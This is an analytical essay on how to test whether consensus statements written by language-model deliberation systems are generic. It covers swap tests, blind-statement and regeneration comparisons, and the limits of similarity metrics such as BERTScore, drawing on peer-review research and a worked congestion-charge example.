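# Tests for generic consensus statements: topic swaps, distinctiveness scores and information measures

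## What makes a consensus statement generic

A consensus statement is a text presented as what a group of people agrees on. Committees, mediators and citizens' assemblies have long written these statements by hand. More recently, researchers have used large language models, which can read a group's written opinions and draft a statement in seconds. Researchers usually judge the draft by asking the group's members whether they approve of it.

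A consensus statement is generic if it would please most groups on most subjects, as "The policy should treat everyone fairly" would. People can approve of such a statement even though it has almost nothing to do with them, and a council that received it would learn nothing about what the group thinks of the proposal. One can test whether a statement is generic by pairing it with the wrong discussion to see if it fits just as well, comparing it with a statement written without hearing anyone's views, trying to identify its source among several candidates, or measuring in bits how much information it carries about its source.

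The *participant pool* is the people whose opinions a statement should express. A *deliberation* is one issue and one pool's opinions on it. *Endorsement* is the pool's approval of a statement, given as ratings, votes or rankings.

### How endorsement becomes the target

The best-known system of this type is the Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, published in *Science*. Participants in groups of up to five each wrote a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the system took these paragraphs as input.

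The system has two language models. A generative model takes all the opinions and writes a batch of candidate statements. A reward model takes one person's opinion and one candidate and predicts how much that person would agree with the candidate. The system uses these predictions to rank the candidates for each participant, and a voting rule picks the winner from these rankings.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) describe a system with two levels of voting. At the first level, the system samples 16 candidate statements and keeps only the winner of a simulated election. It does this four times, and the real participants rank the four winners. Both levels use the Schulze method, under which a candidate that beats every rival head to head always wins. The participants then critique the winning statement, and the system repeats the procedure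 once with the critiques added.

Approval also shapes the two models during training. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the team trained the reward model on participants' rankings, and the generative model on statements that participants had rated as high in quality. They also report that the team removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly.

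A quality rating gives participants some room to mark down an empty statement. But the system searches for the text that this pool of participants will like best. No person or model in the procedure looks at a second deliberation, so the procedure doesn't test whether a different pool would have liked the text just as much.

### Why endorsement cannot detect genericness

The more commitments a statement makes, the fewer people are likely to accept all of it. Suppose that nine people in ten accept any single commitment, and that accepting one has no bearing on accepting another. Then 90% will accept a statement with one commitment, but only about 59% (0.9 to the fifth power) will accept every part of a statement with five. Real people are more forgiving, because they let a clause pass or prefer a statement that commits to something over one that doesn't. That may partly explain why, according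 to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the Habermas Machine gave small groups informative statements. For large groups, though, Tessler and colleagues fear that optimising for endorsement "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance".

In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) raise the same worry about a process in which more than 100 peacebuilders proposed statements and voted on one another's. One of the main filters was a statement's lowest rate of agreement in any group, so it had to do well on every side. They note that people on different sides agree more readily on anodyne or abstract statements than on concrete ones, so a method based only on agreement may favour anodyne statements. They call for automated measures of "anodyneness" to use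 alongside agreement.

This observation comes from experience. They did not test it, and their published votes are mixed evidence for it. Among the messages to residents of the region, a call to condemn violence and promote human dignity drew at least 93% agreement in every group. A demand to end occupation and settlement expansion drew 84% in the least favourable group, the lowest figure of the ten statements. Yet the demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages, which is very concrete, reached 92%, and participants ranked it first among the demands to world leaders. The ten statements cannot settle the matter, because all of them had passed a filter for agreement, and any concrete proposals that failed it are missing from the list.

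Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) come closer to a measurement in *Agora*. Agora is a teaching platform on which users draft a policy and a language model predicts how far each of 90 interviewed people would support it. Forty-four students wrote policies on the minimum wage and on whether firms should prefer domestic applicants, with a $50 bonus for the proposals that drew the most support. One group could listen to the interviewees' reasons, while a second saw only how the predicted support was spread. Predicted support rose from around 50% to roughly 70–75% in both groups, but another language model used a rubric to score the statements' quality and gave the first group an average of 0.46 and the second 0.35. One student in the second group described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" to gain support.

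Ravi and colleagues warn in their rubric that an ambiguous statement (for example, that the wage should be fair) may have high support and low quality. Their lowest grade for specificity is for statements anyone could agree with. The experiment's results are only partly consistent with this warning. The difference in overall quality was of borderline significance (p = 0.053) and came mostly from how often students acknowledged competing perspectives. Specificity hardly differed between the groups. Support was also predicted by a model, without a vote by the interviewees. Statements with equal support can evidently differ in quality, but the study does not establish that seeking support makes statements more generic.

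A classroom demonstration from 1949 suggests that participants themselves might not notice that a statement is generic. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Bertram Forer describes giving 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, handing each of them a sketch supposedly based on their answers. Every student received the same sketch, which Forer had put together largely from a newsstand astrology book. Before he revealed this, the students rated how well it captured their personality on a scale from 0 to 5, and the mean was about 4.3.

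The comparison with consensus statements is imperfect. Forer deceived his students about where the sketch came from, and people may be easier to please about their characters than about road pricing. Participants who rank four candidates can also compare them, whereas each student saw only one sketch. But endorsement has the same limit in both cases. Each student judged whether the sketch was true of them, and most of its sentences were. No student could tell from a single sheet whether it was equally true of the person at the next desk, which would have exposed it as generic. Similarly, endorsement of a consensus statement measures how it fares with one deliberation, whereas genericness depends on how it would fare with others. Polling the first pool more carefully does not measure that.

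A better voting rule does not rule out generic statements either. Chooi and colleagues object to the Schulze method because a slight majority can override everyone else, and they propose a standard called the proportional veto core instead. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the possible alternatives. That share must exceed 1 − *t* + ε, where *t* is the coalition's fraction of the pool and ε is a small tolerance. With ε at zero, a coalition of 30% must agree on more than 70% of the alternatives. The whole pool needs only a share greater than ε, so it can block a platitude if all its members prefer enough of the alternatives, but a pool that likes platitudes will keep it. The new rule changes whose approval counts and for how much, but it still relies only on approval from one pool.

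### Two kinds of genericness

A deliberation has an issue and a participant pool, so a consensus statement can be generic in two ways. It is *issue-generic* if it would work equally well for a different issue. It is *pool-generic* if it fits its issue but would work equally well for a different participant pool.

Suppose a city consults two pools, commuters from the outer suburbs and residents of the centre, on a congestion charge and compulsory voting, in four separate deliberations. On the charge, the commuters complain that few trains run early or late, and several mention neighbours who work nights at the hospital. They would tolerate a morning charge if the money funded a better bus service for them. The residents want less traffic and welcome the charge, but would exempt disabled drivers and others who need a car. On compulsory voting, the commuters worry about fines for people who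 get home after the polls close, and the residents want the ballot to include an option to reject every candidate.

Three statements come out of the commuters' deliberation on the charge:

- **A:** Policy should be fair and regularly reviewed.
- **B:** A congestion charge should spare people with no alternative to driving.
- **C:** Charge from 7 to 10 a.m., exempt night-shift hospital staff, and spend the revenue on the number 14 suburban bus.

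Suppose that 90% of the commuters endorse each of them. On endorsement alone the three are tied. Set against all four deliberations, they come apart:

| Statement | Charge, commuters | Charge, residents | Voting, commuters | Voting, residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| B | fits | fits | does not fit | does not fit |
| C | fits | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit |

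A is issue-generic, and it would also suit either pool. B is clearly about the congestion charge, so a test that only changes the issue would pass it, but B could have been written without hearing from the commuters. C fits only the commuters' deliberation on the charge. A statement can also be specific to the pool but not to the issue, though this is probably rarer. For example, "Whatever the council decides, it should hold the next meeting in the outer suburbs" would suit the commuters on both issues but wouldn't suit the residents on either.

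A statement is generic only relative to certain other issues or pools, so the result depends on which other deliberations are in the comparison. If the second pool had been the hospital's night staff, C might well have fitted them too, and it would have looked pool-generic. If the residents had refused all exemptions, B would have looked distinctive. A generic statement isn't always bad, because sometimes a pool agrees only on a broad principle, and a general statement then reports the result correctly.

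Being generic is different from being vague, and a statement can be either one without the other. A statement is vague when it leaves open what would satisfy it, as A does. Another invented sentence is precise but still generic: "A panel of nine residents, paid from general taxation, should review the policy every twelve months, because conditions change, and should publish objections alongside its findings." It could be applied to the congestion charge, compulsory voting and most other things a council might consider.

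The sentence makes trouble for rubrics as well. Ravi and colleagues score a statement as

*Q* = *V* × (*S*/3 + *J*/2 + *P*)/3,

where *V* (0 or 1) records whether it is a genuine policy statement, *S* (0 to 3) how specific it is, *J* (0 to 2) how well it gives reasons, and *P* (0 or 1) whether it acknowledges other perspectives. The review panel comes with numbers, a source of money, a reason and a place for objections. A scorer could reasonably award it 3, 2 and 1, which makes *Q* equal to 1, full marks for a sentence that fits any issue on the agenda. Some of the rubric's own examples make the same point about pools. "Raise the minimum wage to $15" earns 2 out of 3 for specificity, and a great many different groups of Americans could have written it.

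A vague statement can still be distinctive. "Nobody should have to pay for a distance they did not choose" sets no parameter, and readers could disagree about what it requires. But it is recognisably the view of people who moved to the outer suburbs because they could not afford the centre, and city-centre residents would have had no reason to say it. A scorer for concreteness would mark it down, even though the council could learn a good deal from it about who was speaking. A rubric applied to the text alone may catch many generic statements, since vague ones are often generic, but it will miss some and wrongly flag others. Doing better requires information from other deliberations.

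### The evidence on consensus statements

It seems nobody has yet published a study that scores consensus statements against deliberations they did not come from, or that tries to identify which deliberation a statement came from. The *Science* paper by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues comes close. It turned the opinions and the winning statement into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. It then used a regression to predict the winning statement's embedding as a weighted mixture of the group's opinions. Chooi and colleagues summarise the result as showing that participants in the minority tended to have a non-negligible weight. This is relevant to fairness within the group, but the mixture included only the group's own opinions. Without strangers' opinions for comparison, a positive weight cannot show that the statement depends on what these particular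 people said.

Chooi and colleagues also had language models write common-ground statements for simulated populations. When a model was not properly tuned to the population, its statements did significantly worse on the veto-core measure than those the researchers' algorithm selected. This is some reason to think it matters which pool a model writes for. However, ChatGPT generated the preferences by imitating various personas, and the statements were again judged by how much the pool liked them.

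Much of the method comes from research on image captions, peer reviews and summaries, where generic text was noticed earlier. A caption can be true of many photographs, and a review can consist of remarks that would suit any paper. Researchers in those fields built tests that pair a text with the wrong photograph or paper, and consensus statements can be tested the same way by pairing them with the wrong deliberation.

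## Swap tests: pairing a statement with the wrong deliberation

A swap test scores a statement against the deliberation it came from and against others. It uses a *fit score*, which can be any number that measures how well a statement matches a deliberation, such as the share of words the two have in common or a language model's rating between 0 and 1.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a fit score *s*(*x*, *d*), where *x* is a statement and *d* a deliberation.
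2. Compute *s*(*x*, *d*) for the deliberation that produced the statement.
3. Compute *s*(*x*, *d′*) for other deliberations *d′*. In a *topic swap*, *d′* is about a different issue. In a *pool swap*, *d′* is about the same issue but contains different people's opinions.
4. Take the drop, *s*(*x*, *d*) − *s*(*x*, *d′*), and average it over several choices of *d′*.

A small drop means the statement is generic. The table below gives invented fit scores for the three statements from the congestion-charge example, which all came from the commuters' deliberation on the charge. A is the call for fair and regularly reviewed policy, B is the exemption for people with no alternative to driving, and C is the detailed plan with the number 14 bus. The topic-swap drop is how much a statement's score falls when its own deliberation is replaced with the commuters' deliberation on compulsory voting, and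 the pool-swap drop is how much it falls when the replacement is the residents' deliberation on the charge.

| Statement | Own deliberation | Same issue, other pool | Other issue, same pool | Both changed | Topic-swap drop | Pool-swap drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

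A's score barely changes under either swap, so it fails both. B's score drops by 0.55 when the issue changes, so it passes the topic swap, but it drops by only 0.03 when residents replace the commuters, so it fails the pool swap. C passes both. The "own deliberation" scores don't show these differences, since they all lie between 0.70 and 0.80.

Picking the wrong deliberation at random from a large collection nearly always changes both the issue and the pool. Suppose the collection covers 100 issues, with three pools for each. Only two of the 299 other deliberations share the statement's issue, so a random swap changes the issue more than 99% of the time. B would show an average drop of about 0.57 and look distinctive. To catch this, the tester has to choose pool swaps on purpose, which requires at least two pools that discussed the same issue.

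Predicted approval doesn't work well as a fit score for topic swaps. The commuters would like the number 14 bus whether they had been discussing the congestion charge or compulsory voting, so C would keep a high score when only the issue changed. The score for a topic swap should measure whether the statement expresses what people said in that particular deliberation. Approval makes more sense for pool swaps, where one could, for instance, give the Habermas Machine's reward model the opinions of a different group on the same question. But people often approve of things they would never have thought to ask for. The residents might not object to a suburban bus, which would make C look less distinctive than it is.

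### A formula from automatic peer review

The worked formula for a swap test comes from research on automatic peer review, in which a language model reads a scientific paper and writes a review of it. Gao, Brantley and Joachims (2024), in *REVIEWER2*, wanted reviews that identify problems in the paper at hand and do not look as if they could apply to any other. They compare each generated review with the reviews that human referees wrote of the same paper, and then with the human reviews of different papers. Let *S*(*i*, *j*) be the highest similarity between the generated review of paper *i* and any human review of paper *j*. Their measure is then

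specificity = mean over *i* of [ *S*(*i*, *i*) − mean over *j* ≠ *i* of *S*(*i*, *j*) ].

Scoring every possible pair would take a lot of computation with thousands of papers, so they re-paired the reviews and papers at random ten times and averaged the results. If the similarity score lies between 0 and 1, the average drop in score over random pairings also sets a lower limit on the information, in bits, that the texts carry about their sources.

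Gao and colleagues use the highest similarity because referees raise different points, and a good review need not resemble all of their reviews. This measure would suit consensus statements badly, because a statement that merely repeated one participant's opinion would score as well as one that reflected everybody's. An average over the participants seems better. The highest similarity also tends to rise with the number of opinions, which would favour the deliberation with more participants.

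The similarity measure is BERTScore. It splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a language model named BERT turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. For each token in the human review, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the generated review, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Precision is the same average calculated in the other direction, matching each token in the generated review to the human review. The final score usually combines the two. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey, explains that BERTScore captures similarity of meaning, while older measures count exact matches. For example, "car" can get credit for matching "vehicle".

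Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on human reviews from two machine-learning conferences and tested it on papers from six venues. Some versions generated the review directly from the paper. Others used *aspect prompts*, questions about what the review should cover. In these versions, one model read the paper and wrote the prompts, and a second model wrote a review in response to them. Over 2,000 training steps, or about two passes through the data, specificity fell without aspect prompts and rose with them. In one example without a specific prompt, the review after 500 steps mentioned a "differentiable data generation pipeline". The review at step 2,000 read "The paper is well-written and straightforward. The method is technically sound."

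They explain the fall as a kind of regression to the mean. Suppose both referees of a paper find the theory sound, but one wants another dataset and the other wants a clearer proof. During training, the model has to predict both reviews from the same paper, and the input doesn't indicate which referee wrote which review. The remark about the theory fits both reviews, so the model learns to produce that remark and omit the rest. An aspect prompt indicates which points a particular review covers, so the specific remarks become predictable too.

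Some of Gao and colleagues' other results are consistent with this. Reviews from the version without prompts were, on average, about as similar to a paper's human reviews as those from the version with prompts, but they were less similar to the human review they matched best. Gao and colleagues also generated ten reviews of one paper with each version and plotted them by similarity of meaning. The reviews generated without prompts clustered in the middle of the human ones, while those generated with prompts spread out.

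One paper is weak evidence, and the explanation is incomplete. A language model learns probabilities for the next word, not an average text. If it had learned them perfectly and one sampled from them, specific remarks would turn up as often as human referees make them. Something else probably contributes, such as a way of generating text that favours likely words, or a model too weak to work out which criticism a paper deserves. The gain from aspect prompts could also be partly superficial, since a prompt that names the paper's method makes the review likely to name it too.

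The measured fall does not depend on the explanation, though, and something similar could plausibly happen to a model that learns from consensus statements. Several different statements can suit the same set of opinions, and what they have in common is likely to be bland. A researcher could plot the drop during training, as Gao and colleagues did, to see whether the statements get blander. But their formula would first need to change, because it pairs at random with a different paper, which has a different subject and usually different referees. That changes the equivalent of both the issue and the pool, so a statement like B would pass.

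### Later results with mismatched pairs

In *TreeReview*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to seven versions of automatic reviewing on 80 conference papers. Comparing the generated reviews with human reviews of the same paper gave BERTScores from 83.9 to 85.3 out of 100. Comparing them with human reviews of other papers lowered the score by only 1.8 to 2.6 points. They concluded that such measures fail to capture what makes a review good and relied mainly on a language model as judge instead.

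A drop of two points could mean that all seven versions write generic reviews. It could also mean that BERTScore gives any two reviews of machine-learning papers about 83. I would expect the second reading to explain most of it

A swap may lower BERTScore only slightly even when a review is specific, because the metric matches every token to some partner and reviews in one field share much of their vocabulary. A small drop is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large a drop a specific review can produce. Running the test on reviews by human referees would help to establish that.

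Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan (2026), in *Do Methods Support the Claims?*, had more success with mismatched pairs. They used GPT-4o to assess whether the methods in 20 papers supported the papers' claims of novelty. They then summarised the human and generated reviews under the same four headings, which removes some differences of style and makes the comparison depend more on content. When they compared the summaries, BERTScore distinguished the matching pairs from mismatched controls. This result is compatible with the one in *TreeReview*, because a drop in score can be small and still consistent.

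Several recent measures leave out the source and compare the generated texts with one another. Chang and colleagues use one of these, ITF-IDF, for lists of review comments, and so does *EGTR-Review* (2026). Each comment gets the score

log(*m*/*O*) × log(*W*/*R*),

where *m* is the number of comments on the paper, *O* is roughly how many of them resemble this one, *W* is the number of papers, and *R* is roughly how many papers received a similar comment. The score for a whole system is an average over comments and papers. If a comment has close matches in 50 of 100 papers, the factor log(*W*/*R*) is about 0.7. If it has none outside its own paper, the factor is about 4.6.

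The formula doesn't work for a deliberation that produces a single consensus statement. In that case *m* and *O* are both 1, so log(*m*/*O*) is 0 and every statement scores zero, however distinctive it is. One would have to drop this factor or split the statement into separate claims.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the average similarity between one model's reviews of different papers. *Identifying Aspects in Peer Reviews* (2025) compares only which aspects of a paper each review comments on. By that measure, language models' reviews resembled one another more than human reviews did, which suggests that the models tend to comment on the same things whatever the paper. This measure is coarse because two reviews can both discuss the experiments but make different criticisms.

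Comparing outputs with one another can reveal a model that writes much the same thing about everything, but it cannot show that a distinctive statement matches its source. Among statements on the congestion charge, one calling for a new ferry would look highly distinctive even if no commuter had mentioned a ferry. In a swap test, that statement would fit every deliberation badly, including its own, so its fit would barely drop when it was paired with the wrong one.

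### Asking, renaming and counting

A person can also judge directly whether a text would apply elsewhere. In *MARG*, D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues (2024) asked nine researchers to rate comments on papers using a four-point scale from very generic to very specific, with a generic comment defined as one that "could apply to many papers". MARG is a system in which several copies of the language model GPT-4 divide a paper among themselves and discuss it before commenting. The researchers rated 71% of the comments from MARG's main version as specific or very specific, against 40% for an earlier GPT-4 method (p = 0.08). Among fully accurate comments, they rated 57% of the specific ones as good, but only 19% of the generic ones.

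The question is easy to ask and understand, but raters see only one paper and must imagine the others. Forer's students were in much the same position when they judged their personality sketches. D'Arcy and colleagues found that specific comments were also more often accurate, and suggest, as one explanation, that accuracy makes a comment seem specific. A complaint that the paper has only one baseline is obviously generic when it is wrong, but appears to show an understanding of the paper when it happens to be right. Participants who agree with a consensus statement might similarly feel that it is about them.

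Another option is to have a language model rate specificity. Chang and colleagues did this on a scale from 0 to 10, using nearly the same definition. The model's quality ratings as a whole agreed almost perfectly across repeated runs, but consistent ratings can still be wrong, and language models have biases when used as judges. The model rated the TreeReview system about 12% higher on specificity than the best competing system, while the BERTScore drop put a competing system slightly ahead, by 2.63 to 2.57. The two methods evidently measure different things, and the comparison doesn't show which is more accurate.

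Raters should ask separately whether a consensus statement would suit another issue and whether another group could have written it about the same issue. A rater who has read only the commuters' opinions can probably answer the first question from general knowledge. Without reading the residents' opinions too, the rater can only guess whether they would have produced the same statement.

Another version replaces the issue's name in the text with a different issue and asks whether the result still reads well. This catches generic statements that can pass a topic swap because they name the issue. If A named its issue, it would become "The congestion charge should be fair and regularly reviewed." Many fit scores would then be lower in a deliberation on voting simply because the statement contains the words "congestion charge", so it would look specific. Yet "Compulsory voting should be fair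 and regularly reviewed" also reads well. The same replacement doesn't work for B, since "Compulsory voting should spare people with no alternative to driving" makes little sense.

Renaming also wrongly flags some specific statements as generic. "The congestion charge should exempt people over 80" still reads well if "compulsory voting" replaces "the congestion charge", though it could be a hard-won conclusion of one particular deliberation. A sentence can make sense for an issue even if nobody discussing that issue said anything like it. Renaming is therefore most useful alongside a topic swap, where one can score the statement again after replacing the issue's name with a neutral phrase such as "the policy".

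The crudest version of a swap test counts stock phrases across many inputs. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They searched the weaknesses and suggestions in the reviews for phrases that would suit almost any paper in the field, such as requests for "hyperparameter sensitivity" analysis or "real-world datasets". Llama 4 Scout used each phrase in its reviews of 9 to 37 of the 50 papers, compared with 2 to 24 for Qwen3-VL and 0 to 8 for GPT-5. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of the 192 human reviews.

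GPT-5's highest count, 8 in 50, is a larger share than the human maximum of 14 in 192, but its reviews averaged about 3,400 words and the human ones about 450, and a longer text has more chances to contain any given phrase. Length cannot explain why Llama's counts were so much higher than GPT-5's, because Llama's reviews were shorter.

A phrase count is easy to check by hand, and it can reveal a problem that quality ratings miss. A language-model judge gave Qwen's reviews of these papers an average of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the human reviews, even though Qwen's reviews often used some of the stock phrases. But a count finds only the phrases on the list, and a model can express the same empty idea in new words. It also flags justified complaints, since some papers do need an analysis of hyperparameters. For consensus statements, one could compile a list from a first batch ("balanced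 approach", "all stakeholders") and count how many issues each phrase appears on. This would mostly detect issue-generic text and might miss B, which contains no obvious cliché.

### Fit scores that mostly register the topic

A swap test has the same weaknesses as its fit score, and a common one is that two texts score higher just for being about the same thing. Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, examined this problem in summaries of news articles, using BERTScore and ROUGE, an older measure based on the words that two texts share. Both match words in one summary with words in another, so researchers can see which matches produce the score.

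In their first analysis, they used summaries in which experts had marked every unit of information. If BERTScore measured shared information, it should mostly match phrases that the experts had marked as expressing the same thing. On average, such matches accounted for only 15% of BERTScore and 25% of ROUGE.

They then sorted the matched words by type. Nouns, verbs, names and other keywords counted as signs of a shared topic. A verb counted as shared information only if its subject, its object or both also matched. On one set of news summaries, topic matches accounted for about 58% of BERTScore and information matches for 0.9%. For ROUGE, the figures were about 71% and 2.2%. Results were similar on a second set of summaries.

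The 0.9% probably exaggerates the problem. The definition of information is strict, and Deutsch and Roth acknowledge that it misses the fact conveyed by a phrase like "the Turkish journalist". BERTScore also considers the surrounding words when it compares two nouns, so a match between nouns may reflect a little of what the sentences assert. The 15% from the experts' markings is easier to defend but still low. Deutsch and Roth also tested ten other measures indirectly. All ten correlated more closely with ROUGE than with the experts' scores for shared information, which suggests they have the same weakness.

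This weakness does little harm in a topic swap, and may even help, because that swap is meant to detect a change of subject. B would lose its matches on driving and charges when the issue changed to voting, and would correctly pass. The weakness is a problem in the pool swap, because the commuters and the residents both wrote about charges, cars and exemptions. C might score 0.80 against the commuters and 0.76 against the residents. Its drop of 0.04 would be almost the same as B's 0.03, so the test would no longer separate them. Even reversing a position might not noticeably change the score, because "exempt night-shift hospital staff" and "do not exempt night-shift hospital staff" have nearly every word in common.

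### Whether newer scores do better

Some newer scores separate the topic from the point that someone makes about it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares 65,704 pairs of individual points from human and automatic reviews of 82 papers. It sorts each pair into one of four categories: different targets, the same target but different criticisms, the same criticism but different evidence, or a match in every respect. Two points with the same target but different criticisms count as not similar, even though they share a topic. A pool swap needs the same distinction. If the residents discussed exemptions but wanted them for disabled drivers, C's exemption for hospital staff should not count as a match with their deliberation.

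Fichtl and colleagues compared three ways of matching the concerns in automatic reviews with those in human ones: a language model that was given the paper and told to ignore vague thematic overlap, sentence embeddings, and plain word overlap. The automatic reviews covered 37% of the human concerns according to the language model, 36% according to embeddings and only 13% according to word overlap. The language model and the embeddings gave similar totals, but their results for individual papers correlated at 0.50, and they often differed on which concerns matched. Embeddings may therefore be good enough for an average over many statements but unreliable for any one of them. The comparison does not establish that the language model was right where the two differed.

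Even with careful instructions, a language model can score generic text too highly. Fichtl and colleagues left praise out of their main measure partly because one broad compliment from Llama had matched six compliments from human referees. A generic consensus statement could benefit in the same way. For example, "The charge should take account of people's circumstances" arguably matches both the commuter's point about hospital night shifts and the resident's point about disabled drivers.

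One remedy is to judge specificity separately from relatedness. D'Arcy and colleagues use a language model to rate how closely a generated comment is related to a human one and whether it is less, equally or more specific. The two count as a match only if they are at least moderately related and the generated comment is no less specific. The earlier GPT-4 method matched many human comments when the rules on specificity were lenient but far fewer when they were strict. MARG's main version lost relatively little under the stricter rules. *PaperCritic* (2026) also separates the two judgments, and its instructions include a warning that a long comment can be less specific than a short one.

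These scores are closer to what a pool swap requires, but the evidence for them comes from peer review, where changing the paper usually changes the subject too. Before relying on a score, a researcher can test it on the participants' own opinions. The researcher removes one commuter's opinion, scores it against the other commuters' opinions and against the residents' opinions, and repeats this for everyone. If the commuters' opinions fit the residents' as well as they fit one another, either the two pools think alike or the score does not distinguish them. Reading a sample of the opinions should show which is true.

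## Statements written without hearing the participants, or after hearing different ones

A swap test keeps the statement fixed and compares it with a different deliberation. Another test changes what a language model reads before it writes, and checks whether the statement changes. If the model writes much the same thing whatever the participants said, their opinions had little influence on the statement, even if the participants like it.

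Only someone who can rerun the generator can run this test. Unlike a swap test, it assesses the procedure that writes the statements rather than one particular statement. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) argue that this procedure gives the model a new form of control over the agenda, because the model has to pick out some parts of the opinions and make trade-offs between others, and nobody can see how it does this. In their system, a separate model for each participant scores every possible next token, so the opinions influence the statement word by word, but a reference model, such as an ordinary base model, still proposes the tokens to choose from.

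### Two ways to change the input

A *blind statement* is one that the model writes from the issue alone, without any participant's opinion. For the congestion charge, it might well be similar to B, which says that drivers with no alternative should be spared. If B seems not to draw on the commuters' opinions, generating a few blind statements is a way to check.

*Regeneration* keeps the issue but gives the model another pool's opinions. If the model wrote C after reading the commuters' opinions, the statement it writes after reading the city-centre residents' opinions should no longer mention the number 14 bus, and should probably mention disabled drivers.

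A statement written without the participants' opinions can resemble one written with them because the participants happen to think what the model would predict. Regenerating the statement from a different pool of participants is a better test in this case, provided that the two pools really disagree. If they do and the statement stays the same, the model is not using what they wrote.

Both tests need a comparison with repeated runs on the same input, because language models' output is partly random. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a forerunner of the Habermas Machine that generated 16 candidate statements from one set of opinions, with the order of the opinions shuffled each time to increase variety. Two statements from such a system will differ even if nobody's opinion has changed, so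 a difference between the commuters' statement and the residents' statement does not by itself show that the statements reflect the two groups' opinions.

Suppose a researcher generates ten statements from the commuters' opinions and ten from the residents'. Let *W*₁ be the average similarity between pairs of commuter statements, *W*₂ the same for resident statements, and *A* the average similarity across the two sets. The effect of changing the pool is then

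effect = (*W*₁ + *W*₂)/2 − *A*.

If *W*₁ is 0.84, *W*₂ is 0.80 and *A* is 0.81, the effect is 0.01, and the model writes nearly the same thing for both pools. If *A* is 0.60, the effect is 0.22. To check whether chance could explain an effect, the researcher can shuffle the twenty statements between the two sets many times and recalculate the effect each time. The same formula works when blind statements replace one set.

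All twenty statements are about the congestion charge, so similarity from the shared topic appears in all three averages and cancels out in the subtraction. This similarity was a serious problem for pool swaps. But the subtraction does not help if the similarity score barely changes when a statement's position is reversed.

One can compare how much the pool likes the statements instead of comparing their texts. The two tests can give different results, because a blind statement and an informed one might share hardly any phrases and still be equally popular.

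### Blind statements and simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues compared the popularity of blind and informed statements as part of their work on voting rules. Of 13 political topics, they kept the three most polarising (abortion, the Electoral College and healthcare) and the three least polarising (policing, the environment and trust in elections). For each topic, they ran ten replications with 100 synthetic voters, drawn from a published set of personas with attributes such as age, job, religion and political views.

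In each replication, a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, wrote one statement on behalf of each voter. It then ranked all 100 statements from each voter's point of view by repeatedly picking the ten best and ten worst of those that remained. Chooi and colleagues took four random samples of 20 voters and 20 statements from each replication, which gives about 40 runs per topic. They gave the methods they were comparing only the sample, but the score depended on all 100 voters.

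Four of the methods used a GPT model to write a new statement. The blind version gave the model only the topic. Another also gave it the 20 statements, a third gave it the statements and the 20 voters' rankings of them, and a fourth gave it descriptions of the 20 voters. The simulated voters then placed the new statement in their rankings of the original 100 statements.

The score is the *critical epsilon*, the smallest tolerance ε at which no coalition can block the statement under the veto rule that Chooi and colleagues propose. Each coalition's result is its fraction of the voters plus the share of the alternatives that all its members prefer to the statement, minus 1. The critical epsilon is the highest of these results, or zero if none is positive. For example, if 30% of the voters all prefer the same 80% of the alternatives to the statement, and no other coalition has a higher result,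 the critical epsilon is 0.10.

Lower values are therefore better. One sentence in the description of the experiment associates better methods with "relatively large" values, but this must be a mistake, since it contradicts the definition and the way Chooi and colleagues interpret their results.

These are the average scores for the mixed population:

| Topic | Blind | After 20 statements | Statements and rankings | With voter descriptions | Random existing statement |
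|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0103 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0609 |
| Electoral College | 0.0093 | 0.0108 | 0.0053 | 0.0060 | 0.0108 |
| Healthcare | 0.0080 | 0.0090 | 0.0038 | 0.0040 | 0.0082 |
| Policing | 0.0045 | 0.0128 | 0.0025 | 0.0040 | 0.0103 |
| Environment | 0.0085 | 0.0168 | 0.0080 | 0.0058 | 0.0108 |
| Trust in elections | 0.0200 | 0.0238 | 0.0095 | 0.0105 | 0.0072 |

On five of the six topics, all but abortion, the blind statement did better than the one written after reading 20 statements. On policing, the blind statement's score was about a third of the other statement's.

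The ratios make the differences look larger than they are. With 100 voters and 100 statements, each run's score is a multiple of 0.01. The policing averages come from totals of about 0.18 and 0.51 over 40 runs, so two or three bad runs could account for the gap. The table of averages has no standard errors. I see no sign that reading the statements helped on topics other than abortion, but I would not conclude that it did harm.

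It also had little room to help. Except on abortion, a statement picked at random from the 100 did about as well as the blind one, and on trust in elections it did much better. Most statements on these topics were hard for any coalition to block, presumably because the prompt asked each persona for a "bridging statement" of two to four sentences that looked for common ground and did not mention who the speaker was.

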